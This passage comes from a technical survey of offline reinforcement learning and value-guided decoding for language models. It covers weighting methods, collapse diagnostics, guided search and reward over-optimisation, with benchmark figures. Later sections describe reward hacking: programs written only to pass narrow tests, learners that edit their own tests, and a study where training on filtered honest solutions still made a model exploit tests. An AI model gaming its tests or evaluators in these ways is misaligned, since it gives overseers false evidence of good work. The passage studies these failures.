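The gain on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was much smaller, at 1.2 points over the plain method. Oh and colleagues point out that this model had already received instruction training and tends to benefit less from further training on maths. FPA also added little on programming problems, where Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 41.6% over three runs with FPA, against 40.9% with the plain method.

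The choice of λ matters more than Oh and colleagues suggest. On Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy was 48.7% with λ at 1, 51.8% at 2 and 47.4% at 5. They chose 2 using the held-out problems, which is fair, but FPA barely beats DPO with λ at 1 and does worse than DPO at 5.

FPA's advantage was clearer when training continued much longer. Under the plain method, right and wrong attempts both kept losing probability, and accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems dropped sharply near 14,000 steps. With FPA, right attempts kept most of their probability, and accuracy stayed fairly stable.

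Several variants on Qwen3-4B-Base help to explain the improvement:

| Variant | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain method | 46.3% |
| Learning rate that decays faster | 42.7% |
| Reward for wrong attempts changed from −1 to −0.5 | 45.1% |
| KL penalty added | 48.4% |
| FPA weights on wrong attempts only | 47.9% |
| FPA weights on right attempts only | 18.6% |
| FPA weights on both | 51.8% |

Reducing the push against particular attempts at the right time helped, but making all updates smaller or halving the penalty for every wrong attempt did not.

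Using FPA weights only on right attempts caused training to collapse. The unweighted updates against wrong attempts also lowered the probability of right ones, and FPA then predicted a further fall and reduced their weight. For example, if the probability of a token in a right attempt falls from 0.5 to 0.4, its weight is only 0.23 when λ is 2. The lower weight weakens the reinforcement that would raise the probability again.

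Oh and colleagues attribute FPA's benefit mainly to weakening harmful updates from wrong attempts. The collapse shows that this is necessary, but using FPA weights on wrong attempts alone brought only 1.6 of the 5.5 points gained. The other 3.9 points appeared only when right attempts received FPA weights too.

The usual KL penalty is calculated on text from the model being trained, which a fixed log does not contain. Oh and colleagues therefore calculated theirs on text from the starting model, which discourages training from making that text less likely. FPA beat this version by 3.4 points, but about two-thirds of that gap came from one benchmark of grade-school problems. On the other six benchmarks, the KL penalty scored close to FPA, and slightly higher on two.

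### Tapering the push against wrong attempts

Le Roux and colleagues use a different weight in Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR). Right attempts always have a weight of 1, as in imitation. For a wrong attempt, the weight is

the smaller of 1 and π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

where μ is the behaviour policy. If the current model is half as likely as the behaviour policy to write a wrong attempt, the weight is 0.5. If it is a hundredth as likely, the weight is 0.01. They prove that this removes the unlimited gain from lowering wrong attempts, and that any fixed minimum weight above zero would bring it back.

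TOPR's weight falls much faster than the plain method's because it doesn't adjust for length. Suppose training lowers the probability of every token in a wrong 200-token solution from 0.9 to 0.85. The plain method's weight also falls from 0.9 to 0.85. TOPR's weight falls from 1 to about 0.00001, so the solution has almost no further effect on training.

In tests on grade-school maths with Llama 3 8B, training on fixed attempts without a probability weight worked well at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's solutions did not state an answer in the required form. PPO stopped improving because it ignores attempts once their probability has changed by more than a set amount. DPO did better than both, but TOPR did best, beating even training on right attempts alone.

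Once the push fades in this way, a log can contain many wrong attempts. Le Roux and colleagues varied the balance between right and wrong attempts by subtracting a constant c from every reward, which gives right attempts a weight of 1 − c and wrong ones a weight of 1 + c. In a log with equal numbers of each, setting c to 0.8 reduces the right attempts' share of the total weight to 10%. TOPR worked best when this share was between 10% and 20%, and accuracy fell markedly when the share was above 50%.

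Tapering the weights of wrong attempts as they become unlikely works only if right attempts keep their full weight. When wrong attempts dominate, training lowers the probability of most logged attempts, including the right ones. Tapering the weights of right attempts too prevented the model from recovering, because right solutions that had become unlikely received little reinforcement.

### Text that the model no longer reaches

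Tapering a whole attempt avoids a problem that arises from weighting each token separately. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) studied this problem in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* by running GRPO on much older text than usual. Their method, μ-GRPO, generates a large log, trains on it for 1,024 updates, and repeats this four times.

GRPO normally ignores updates that would take a token's probability further outside 80–120% of its original value. When training used old text, this limit removed so much of the training signal that the model stopped improving early. Widening the range to 0–500% let it learn quickly, but training later collapsed. Before the collapse, tokens in wrong attempts became far less likely than when the model had written them.

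Tian and colleagues found the source of the collapse by leaving out different parts of wrong attempts. They identified tokens whose probability had fallen below one ten-thousandth of its original value. Leaving out only these tokens did not prevent the collapse, but leaving out the other tokens after the first of them did.

In the shirt problem, suppose training has made opening B, "25% of 40 is 10, so it costs $10", almost impossible. A stored attempt continues with "10% tax adds $1", which is correct arithmetic for a price of $10. Given the stored opening, the model may still assign those words a high probability, so token-by-token training keeps lowering it. This penalises a correct way to calculate tax after an opening the model almost never produces, and the damage can spread to solutions that start correctly.

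μ-GRPO therefore drops a wrong attempt entirely once any of its tokens falls below the threshold. This removed between 0.2% and 4% of tokens on average, depending on the model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 41.8% when the usual limits were applied to equally old text and 47.3% for ordinary GRPO with fresher text. μ-GRPO matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of five models, but scored 48.2% against 50.3% on Qwen3-8B-Base. These are the best results from repeated tests on the benchmarks themselves, so they are probably somewhat high for every method.

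Combining the four stages into one reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 48.0% to 45.7%, with the same number of updates. Dropping harmful attempts thus made old text much safer to use, but it did not make up for the lack of newer attempts.

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrects for old text in another way. It uses a random test to decide whether the current model could plausibly have produced each stored token, and gives tokens that pass a weight of 1. But the test takes the preceding text as given, so "10% tax adds $1" could still pass after an opening that the model no longer produces.

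### More precise labels and direct protection

If individual steps are labeled, training can push against the wrong tax step without also pushing against the correct discount step. However, the right and wrong versions of the tax step still share words. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 10,000 pairs of steps and found that FPA still helped, averaging 47.3% accuracy, against 44.8% for the plain method and 44.2% for DPO. All three methods did worse than when trained on the model's own complete attempts, but the pairs came from other models, so this doesn't show that step labels are less useful.

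Another option is to protect right attempts directly. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that applies only when part of an answer loses probability, and only to the tokens responsible. The penalty prevented collapse in online training with a search engine.

Keeping correct attempts probable does not guarantee better accuracy, though. Oh and colleagues also tested two versions of DPO designed to stop preferred answers from losing probability. One also trains the model to imitate those answers, and the other penalises any fall below their starting probability. On Qwen3-4B-Base, they reached 45.3% and 44.9%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary DPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version with the penalty beat ordinary DPO by 1.6 points.

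### Warning signs of a collapse

A drop in the probability the model assigns to correct attempts is the earliest warning. Deng and colleagues tracked this probability during online GRPO training. It first stayed level while rewards rose, then fell slowly between about steps 60 and 120, although rewards were still rising and gradients looked normal. After step 120 it fell sharply. The model's word choices also became much more random, but its answers stayed about the same length, so checking length would not have revealed the problem.

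Developers training offline can check whether right attempts are losing probability by recalculating the probabilities of those already in the log. This takes little compute because it doesn't require generating any text. A fall that speeds up is more worrying than a slow one, which is not always a reason to stop. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 7.5 points under the plain method while its right attempts were losing probability.

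Gradient spikes come later and give less warning. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, gradients surged as the probability of right answers dropped sharply, and rewards had begun to fall before the final explosion. Oh and colleagues also saw a spike at the point of collapse when they applied FPA only to right attempts. Many training programs limit the size of each update, which can hide growing gradients. Le Roux and colleagues found that gradients kept growing under an untapered version of their method, even though this limit kept its accuracy similar to TOPR's. Developers therefore need to record the gradient's size before applying the limit.

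Accuracy on new problems falls last. In the long training run with the plain method, the weights on many wrong attempts dropped below 0.2 only after accuracy had started to fall, too late to prevent the collapse.

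## Using the values to steer generation

Developers can also leave the model's weights unchanged and use a value function to choose among possible continuations while the model answers a question. Training the value function on a fixed log requires no new text, but using it requires extra generation for every question, because the model has to write several continuations for each one it keeps.

### Reweighting the next token

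One procedure applies the formula for the best KL-penalised policy directly. At each step, the system multiplies the model's probability for every candidate token by exp(Q(s, a)/β), rescales the results to sum to 1, and samples the next token. If the soft values are exact, this samples from π*, the policy that the training methods are designed to approximate.

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that average scores are a poor substitute for soft values for steering generation. In its example, one branch always earns 0.1, while the other earns 1 on 5% of attempts and 0 on the rest. A system guided by the averages, 0.1 and 0.05, nearly always takes the first branch when β is small. The soft value takes into account that the system will also guide the later steps, and so could steer the second branch towards the full score of 1.

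In the shirt example with β at 0.25, soft values give opening A a probability of 0.75 and opening C 0.18, while plain success rates give A 0.87 and C 0.10. C is more likely with soft values because later guidance can avoid many of the mistakes that usually follow it.

When scores are 0 or 1, exp(Q/β) equals 1 − p + p · exp(1/β), where p is the reference policy's chance of success after the token. The value model only has to predict p, so developers can change β without retraining the model.

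Zhou and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter value model to guide much larger models. It raised Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 78.4% on GSM8K, and Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1% on 500 MATH problems. These value models were not fully offline, since the guided model helped generate a second round of training data. A comparison method that learned ordinary values from a fixed dataset reached 77.8% on GSM8K, so most of that gain did not depend on new data. However, the comparison method moved the model more than twice as far from the reference policy (a KL divergence of 6.39 against 2.65).

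### Keeping the best partial solutions

Beam search applies the values to whole steps. In Wang and colleagues' version for OREO, the model generates B possible next steps for each of B partial solutions, and the search keeps the B results with the highest values.

Suppose B is 2 and the search has kept openings A and C of the shirt problem. The model writes two next steps for each, and the value model scores all four:

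| Opening | Next step | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| A: "25% off leaves $30" | "10% of 30 is 3, so add $3" | 0.96 |
| A: "25% off leaves $30" | "adding the tax gives $40" | 0.05 |
| C: "with tax first, $44" | "25% of 44 is 11, so take off $11" | 0.93 |
| C: "with tax first, $44" | "taking off $25 leaves $19" | 0.02 |

The search keeps the steps valued at 0.96 and 0.93, both of which lead to $33, and discards the other two. If the value model had mistakenly scored "$40" at 0.95, that step would have replaced the correct continuation of C.

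Beam search cannot return to a partial solution it has dropped, whereas sampling from a reweighted distribution leaves every continuation some chance. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example where beam search does much worse than this sampling even though the values contain no errors. In that example, beam search drops the better branch early unless the beam width grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

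Wang and colleagues tested beam search with OREO's value model on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. With a beam width of 7, accuracy improved by a relative 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on the 500 MATH problems, or about nine percentage points each, over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The search compared 49 candidates at every step, while greedy decoding writes one answer, so this early result doesn't show whether the search beats other uses of the same computation. On household tasks, where the system cannot explore several courses of action at once, it sampled a few actions and took the one with the highest estimated value. Success rates levelled off at about five sampled actions.

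*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model with guided beam search was about as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter model on three maths datasets.

### Choosing among finished answers

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n complete solutions and the system returns the one with the highest value. Majority voting returns the most common final answer and needs no value model. Weighted voting combines the two by adding up the values of the solutions that reach each answer and returning the answer with the highest total.

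Suppose three solutions to the shirt problem end at $33, with values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and a fourth ends at $34, with a value of 0.9. Best-of-n returns $34, but weighted voting returns $33 because the three values add up to 2.1, more than the 0.9 of the single overrated solution. Voting requires answers short enough to match, so it is harder to apply to proofs.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a majority vote over eight unguided answers scored 85.8%, compared with 78.4% for one guided answer, but required generating about eight times as much text. When the same value model also chose the final answer by picking the highest-valued of eight, token-level guidance added almost nothing, raising accuracy from 85.9% to 86.0%. With weighted voting, guidance helped slightly, raising accuracy from 88.5% to 89.2%.

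*KARL* (2026), a report on models that search documents to answer questions, also found that weighted voting beat majority voting and that best-of-n was weaker.

### Guided search on long reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens without clear divisions into steps. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a value model to score the text at any token and uses it to choose between blocks of 4,096 tokens.

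Models of four sizes wrote 14 solutions to each of about 50,000 maths problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B then completed each solution from four random points. Removing problems with no correct completion left 2.5 million examples, containing over 30 billion tokens. The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model offline on these examples to predict whether each completion would be correct, wrong or unfinished.

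With a budget of 256 generations, the search starts each step with 128 partial answers, generates two new blocks for each, and keeps the better half. The budget can also be split among several independent searches. A weighted vote decides the final answer. The table gives average accuracy on four high-school competitions with 30 problems each.

| Model that writes the answers | Generations | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Guided search |
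|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 128 | 50.5% | – | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 64 | 59.6% | – | 61.0% |

For the smallest model, more than half of the six-point gain over majority voting came from weighting the votes. The search added 2.5 points, or three problems out of 120. Choosing blocks at random did worse, so the value model contributed to the search. But searching did not bring the same benefit when best-of-n was used to choose the final answer.

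Guided search's lead over majority voting nearly disappeared with the 14B model, and on one of the four competitions guided search scored 59.6% while majority voting scored 67.0%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the value model evaluated the 14B model's reasoning poorly because it had been trained on completions from a much weaker model. The smaller budget may also have contributed.

Scoring the blocks took well under 1% of the computation needed to generate them. Answers found by the search averaged about 11,200 tokens, so 256 generations come to roughly 2.9 million tokens per problem. The search still needed less computation than majority voting to reach the same accuracy.

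### Why a wider search can do worse

A wider search is more likely to find a good solution, but also more likely to find a bad one that the value model overrates. Suppose the system samples several openings for the shirt problem, keeps the one with the highest estimated value and has the language model finish normally. The value model estimates the values of openings A, B and C correctly but gives D, which never leads to a correct answer, a value of 0.9.

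| Openings sampled | Chance that D is among them | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 4% | 75% |
| 16 | 15% | 68% |
| 64 | 47% | 42% |
| 256 | 92% | 6% |

With four openings, the system usually finds A and rarely finds D. With 256, it almost always finds D and selects it. The value model has the same single error in every row.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured this effect with two 7-billion-parameter models. They compared guided beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes separate attempts without guidance. For each method, they measured coverage, the share of problems for which it produced at least one correct answer.

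Guided search was well ahead of repeated sampling when each method produced one answer. On GSM8K, a search guided by a process reward model led by over 20 points at one answer, but it was behind at 16 and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook a search guided by a value model at four answers and led by about 20 points at 32. The search lost even though it generated eight candidate steps for every partial solution it kept.

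Search guided by the value model fell furthest behind on the hardest problems, where search should be most useful. With 32 answers, it trailed by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and 24 on the hardest. The gap on the hardest problems grew to 33 points when the value model was trained only on easier ones.

In 77–89% of failed searches, the model had written a partial solution that could still succeed, but the search dropped every such solution at some step. These figures probably overstate the value model's mistakes. On MATH, the researchers counted a partial solution as viable if any of 16 completions succeeded. By that test, opening B would count as viable 81% of the time, even though a good value model should usually reject it.

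These results are compatible with the gains from guided search on long reasoning. Coverage counts a correct answer even if the system can't identify it, so it suits tasks with a reliable checker, such as formal proofs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues instead measured the accuracy of one final answer. Their search also relied less heavily on the values, since it kept half the candidates at each choice and made only about three choices per answer, while Yu, Li and Wang's search kept one candidate in eight at every step.

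*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested search widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. When the scores came from the model's own confidence, widening the search lowered Llama's accuracy from 59.7% to 54.3% and Mistral's from 42.4% to 38.5%, and left Qwen's unchanged. A process reward model raised the accuracy of all three by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The researchers did not find the width at which these gains would end, because even width 4 took about a week of GPU time per subject and run.

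They also estimate the largest useful number of candidates as 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), where Δ is the true difference in quality between right and wrong steps and σ is the typical size of the scorer's random errors. This gives about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ and 91 when it is three times σ. Beyond that number, the best-scoring wrong step should outscore a single right one on average. Even then, the right step is chosen more often than it would be in a random draw, so random errors alone do not explain why Llama and Mistral did worse with search than without it. More likely, the scores consistently favoured some wrong steps, as the value model favours D in the example.

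Keeping more partial solutions offers some protection. Among 64 sampled openings, D appears at least once 47% of the time but at least twice only 13% of the time, so it rarely fills both places in a search that keeps two. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves that a wider beam reduces this risk without removing it, and that the risk accumulates over successive steps. Its search method therefore adds a penalty for keeping similar partial solutions, which are likely to share the same scoring error. The paper reports average improvements of 17–35% over ordinary guided search, with no retraining.

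### When to steer instead of train

Steering is useful when developers can't change a model's weights, but each method requires a different kind of access to the model. Best-of-n requires only finished answers. Beam search requires a model that can continue a given partial solution, and reweighting requires the model's next-token probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide.

Steering also makes it easier to change the evaluator. If developers revise the rules for scoring code, they can rescore the log and retrain only a small value model, leaving the large model unchanged. They can undo the change by switching off the value model.

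Value guidance may also help when a model has learned a shortcut that further training does not remove. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a model that had to find a path through a simple branching graph but had learned to pick the first branch at random. Several methods that update the model's weights, including DPO, failed to correct this. Value guidance brought accuracy close to 100%, including when the value model had learned from a fixed dataset.

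Training usually takes less total compute than steering when a model answers many questions, because it doesn't have to be repeated for each one. Developers who steer generation may also have to retrain the value model whenever they replace the model it guides, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues expect to do with theirs.

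## How optimising against an imperfect evaluator goes wrong

A wide search does badly when it finds a wrong step that the value model overrates. Training has the same weakness, and a small β has much the same effect as a wide search because it lets the model move further towards whatever scores highest.

Suppose an evaluator scores openings A, B and C of the shirt problem at their true chances of success (0.8, 0.1 and 0.5) but gives D a score of 1.0. D is the opening "25% off and 10% tax make 15% off, so $34", which is fluent but has a true chance of success of 0. As before, training changes only the first step. The table shows the best KL-penalised policy for five values of β.

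| β | Probability of A | Probability of D | KL divergence | Evaluator's score | True success | True success if D scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 2.04 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 4.58 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

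The evaluator's score improves in every row. True success peaks at about 0.73, when β is near 0.17, and then falls to zero. Developers who watched only the evaluator's score would choose the worst model in the table. If the evaluator scored D correctly, lowering β would do no harm.

The best policy multiplies each opening's starting probability by exp(score/β). The evaluator rates D only 0.2 above A, and the starting model writes A 50 times as often. D becomes more likely than A once exp(0.2/β) exceeds 50, which happens when β falls below about 0.051. If the starting model wrote D a hundred times less often, that would only lower this threshold to about 0.023.

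An ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the danger. The evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the true chances of success when each opening is weighted by how often the starting model writes it. The one error barely affects this correlation because it involves only 1% of the text, but training then makes that 1% the most common text.

Choosing the highest-scoring step favours overestimates even when the evaluator's errors have no consistent direction. Suppose all the steps are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. On average, the top-scoring step will be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations when chosen from 10 steps, 2.5 from 100, and 3.2 from 1,000.

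### Rare errors, common errors and noise

An error on a common step does harm sooner. Suppose the evaluator scores D correctly but gives B 0.9 instead of 0.1, and the model writes B 30% of the time. True success starts at 0.525, falls to 0.52 with β at 1 and to 0.47 with β at 0.25, and approaches 0.1 as β approaches zero. Optimisation helps at first only if the evaluator's scores correlate positively with true success on the starting model's own openings. Here the correlation is slightly negative, so true success falls from the start.

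*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in tests of best-of-n selection with learned reward models, true reward usually rose before it fell, but with some reward models it fell as soon as selection began.

Common errors are at least easier to find. A set of eight attempts at the shirt problem has a 94% chance of including opening B, so anyone who reads a few highly scored attempts is likely to notice it. Opening D rarely appears in so few attempts.

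Random scoring mistakes are less harmful than consistent ones, as long as each step appears often enough. If an answer checker reverses 20% of its scores at random, the average scores of the four openings become 0.68, 0.26, 0.5 and 0.2. Their order stays the same, but the differences between them shrink to 60% of their true size, which has the same effect on training as raising β by two-thirds.

A fixed log can turn such noise into bias. A step that appears only once keeps whatever score it received, and every pass over the data reuses that score. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers, and the log contains 100 different wrong approaches, each tried once. There is an 87% chance that the log marks at least one of them as correct. More passes over the log cannot correct this, but new attempts at the same approaches could. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*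 found that over-optimisation was worse when the reward model had noisy labels or less training data, but that it sometimes appeared without any noise.

### What changes when the log is fixed

D could get a score of 1.0 in two ways. The score may be a value model's estimate with no data behind it, because no attempt in the log began with D. Or the evaluator may give high scores to finished answers that begin with D, as a reward model might if confident writing raised its scores.

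Online training with an answer checker would correct the guess. Once D's probability reached 0.13, about one in eight new attempts would start with D, and the checker would score them all 0. Offline training has no such correction, even as the model moves towards text that is rare in the log.

New attempts don't help if the evaluator overrates D, since each one receives the same wrong score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, argues that the training record cannot reveal such errors. The same prompts, answers and checker labels may fit several accounts of which answers are correct. Probabilities and gradients don't help to choose between these accounts, because they come from the same labels. Rising reward can therefore hide a growing share of exploits. The same argument applies to a stored log, unless someone has checked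 some of the attempts in another way.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) points out that a KL penalty keeps a model near its starting point regardless of how well the log covers the model's outputs. Suppose people wrote the log and never opened with C, while the starting model does so 19% of the time. The model can then open with C more often and incur only a small KL penalty, even though any estimate of C's value would be a guess.

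Training offline offers some protection because a fixed log contains only the exploits that its attempts already used, and developers can search for these before training starts. An online learner can find new exploits during training, such as writing a program that edits its own tests, and be rewarded for them.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gives an early example of the online danger. It describes game-playing systems trained on rewards predicted by a model of human preferences. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, systems trained against a frozen reward model did much worse than those whose reward model kept learning. The frozen model resembled an offline evaluator, but the systems generated new experience and could keep searching for the model's weaknesses.

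This protection is strongest when training uses only the recorded scores of finished attempts. It is weaker when a learned value model also estimates the value of steps outside the log, because training can exploit that model's errors. The trained model may also apply a trick from a few stored attempts to many new problems.

### How different evaluators fail

The kind of error depends on what the evaluator checks.

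| Evaluator | Typical error | What training may encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer checker | Accepts a correct final answer however the model reached it | Guesses and faulty reasoning that happen to work |
| Unit tests | Cover only some of the possible inputs | Programs written for the tested inputs |
| Reward model | Rewards features that usually accompany good answers, such as length | More of those features, whether or not they help |
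| Judge of reasoning steps | Checks some qualities of good reasoning and misses others | Reasoning that satisfies only the checks |

Exact answer checkers are the hardest to exploit, because the final answer has to be right. They can reject correct answers in an unexpected format, but this mainly wastes good attempts. Program tests are easier to exploit. If the only test of a price calculator is a $40 shirt that should come to $33, a program that always returns 33 will pass.

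Optimising a reward that ignores the answer can improve accuracy much less than the rise in reward suggests. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with online training on questions about charts. When the reward depended only on the format of the response, it rose to 4.7 times its starting level, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its own. The gain in accuracy per unit of reward was 0.172, compared with 0.724–0.769 for rewards that took the answer into account.

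When a judge scores the reasoning as well as the answer, what it fails to check still matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a test in which models explained decisions by citing the features that determined them. An exact program could check these explanations, so the researchers could replace it with weaker judges and measure the damage. All the runs started from the same fine-tuned model, which scored 0.731, and lasted 150 training steps.

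With the exact check as the reward, the average score on new cases rose to 0.871. Another judge checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to support the decision, so it could not detect unnecessary ones. One model trained with this judge cited eight features when three would have been enough. Its explanations were of ordinary length, so a word limit would not have exposed the problem.

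A partial judge can mislead training, but rewarding only the final outcome failed for a different reason. The reward almost never distinguished one attempt from another, so training received no signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the true score drifted down to 0.714. The exact check avoided both problems, but few real tasks have one. Its result also comes from only two runs, which scored 0.838 and 0.905.

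### Right answers by bad reasoning

Faulty reasoning reaches the right answer more often on some tasks than others. Suppose a model knows how to solve 10% of a set of multiple-choice questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It will answer 32.5% correctly, and guesses will account for 69% of those correct answers. If it knows how to solve half the questions, guesses account for only 20%. So the correct attempts in a log are least trustworthy on the hardest questions. The problem is much smaller when answers can be any number, because random guesses rarely succeed.

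Setlur and colleagues' experiment with misleading steps showed that imitating bad reasoning can make a model worse even when every answer is right. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 LessWrong post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, describes a more surprising form of the problem from a later experiment, in which training a model on honest solutions made it more likely to cheat.

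Researchers gave a model programming problems with instructions that encouraged it to exploit the tests. They used an automatic filter to discard every solution that did so, and read many of the remaining solutions themselves in case the filter had missed an exploit. They then removed the instructions from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining solutions. The model became more likely to exploit tests, even on new problems of the same kind.

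A likely explanation is that the solutions kept some of the reasoning that the original instructions had encouraged. An analysis later added to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* found that about half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. The final programs were honest, but the model may have learned to pay more attention to the tests.

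The visible reasoning may not explain the whole effect. When one of the researchers read ten randomly chosen traces, seven looked innocent, two were suspicious and one was borderline. Still, a fixed log offers less protection than it seems to, because the trained model used exploits even though every exploit had been removed from the log. This is especially relevant to developers who generate attempts with special instructions and then leave those instructions out of the training data.

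### Measured curves for reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall of true quality in a setting where they could calculate it. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised language models against these proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

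They used both best-of-n selection and online reinforcement learning with PPO. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the average gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The gain rises faster at first when a is larger and starts to decline earlier when b is larger. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

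Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, a KL divergence of about 6. The formula correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 answers, a divergence of about 10. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimisation could go further before quality declined. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size.

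Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. The gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger policy started with a higher score and had less to gain. They tested only these two sizes, and warned that a model capable of deliberately manipulating its evaluator might not follow the same curves.

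A given KL divergence represents different amounts of optimisation in different methods. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

The smooth curves appear only when the results are averaged over many questions. For a single question, the gold score can fall and then rise as the number of candidate answers grows. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from ten candidates, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

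Random error in the proxy cannot account for the decline on its own. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gold gain is the proxy's gain multiplied by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

When the noise has half the variance of the gold score, two-thirds of the apparent gain is real. Such noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful.

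### How much optimisation the data can support

A newer study connects the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain cannot exceed

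σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The best of m draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log m) above the average when m is large. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of these are relevant to the prompt, the data can only help choose the best of about 2pM answers. Moving the model further doesn't add information about any others. With 300,000 comparisons and p at one in a thousand, about 600 answers are relevant, and the bound stops growing at a KL divergence of about log 600, or 6.4. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by only about 0.7.

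Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 stored comparisons, then used them to select among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold gain, compared with 57.1% for a linear fit in M.

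The evidence is clearer for diminishing returns than for this exact formula. A line in log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, although √log M did significantly better for the larger proxies. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

The general trend survived when Aouad and colleagues replaced the gold model's choices with random ones that favoured the better answer, which changed 33.6% of the labels. Such mistakes fall mostly on pairs of similar quality and have no consistent direction, so the test provides little evidence about bias. They also selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, rather than training a policy.

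### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO trains on stored pairs and has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its results can follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used 92,000 preference pairs, seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO (which penalises any departure from a fixed gap between the log-ratios) and SLiC (which applies no penalty once the gap is large enough). GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

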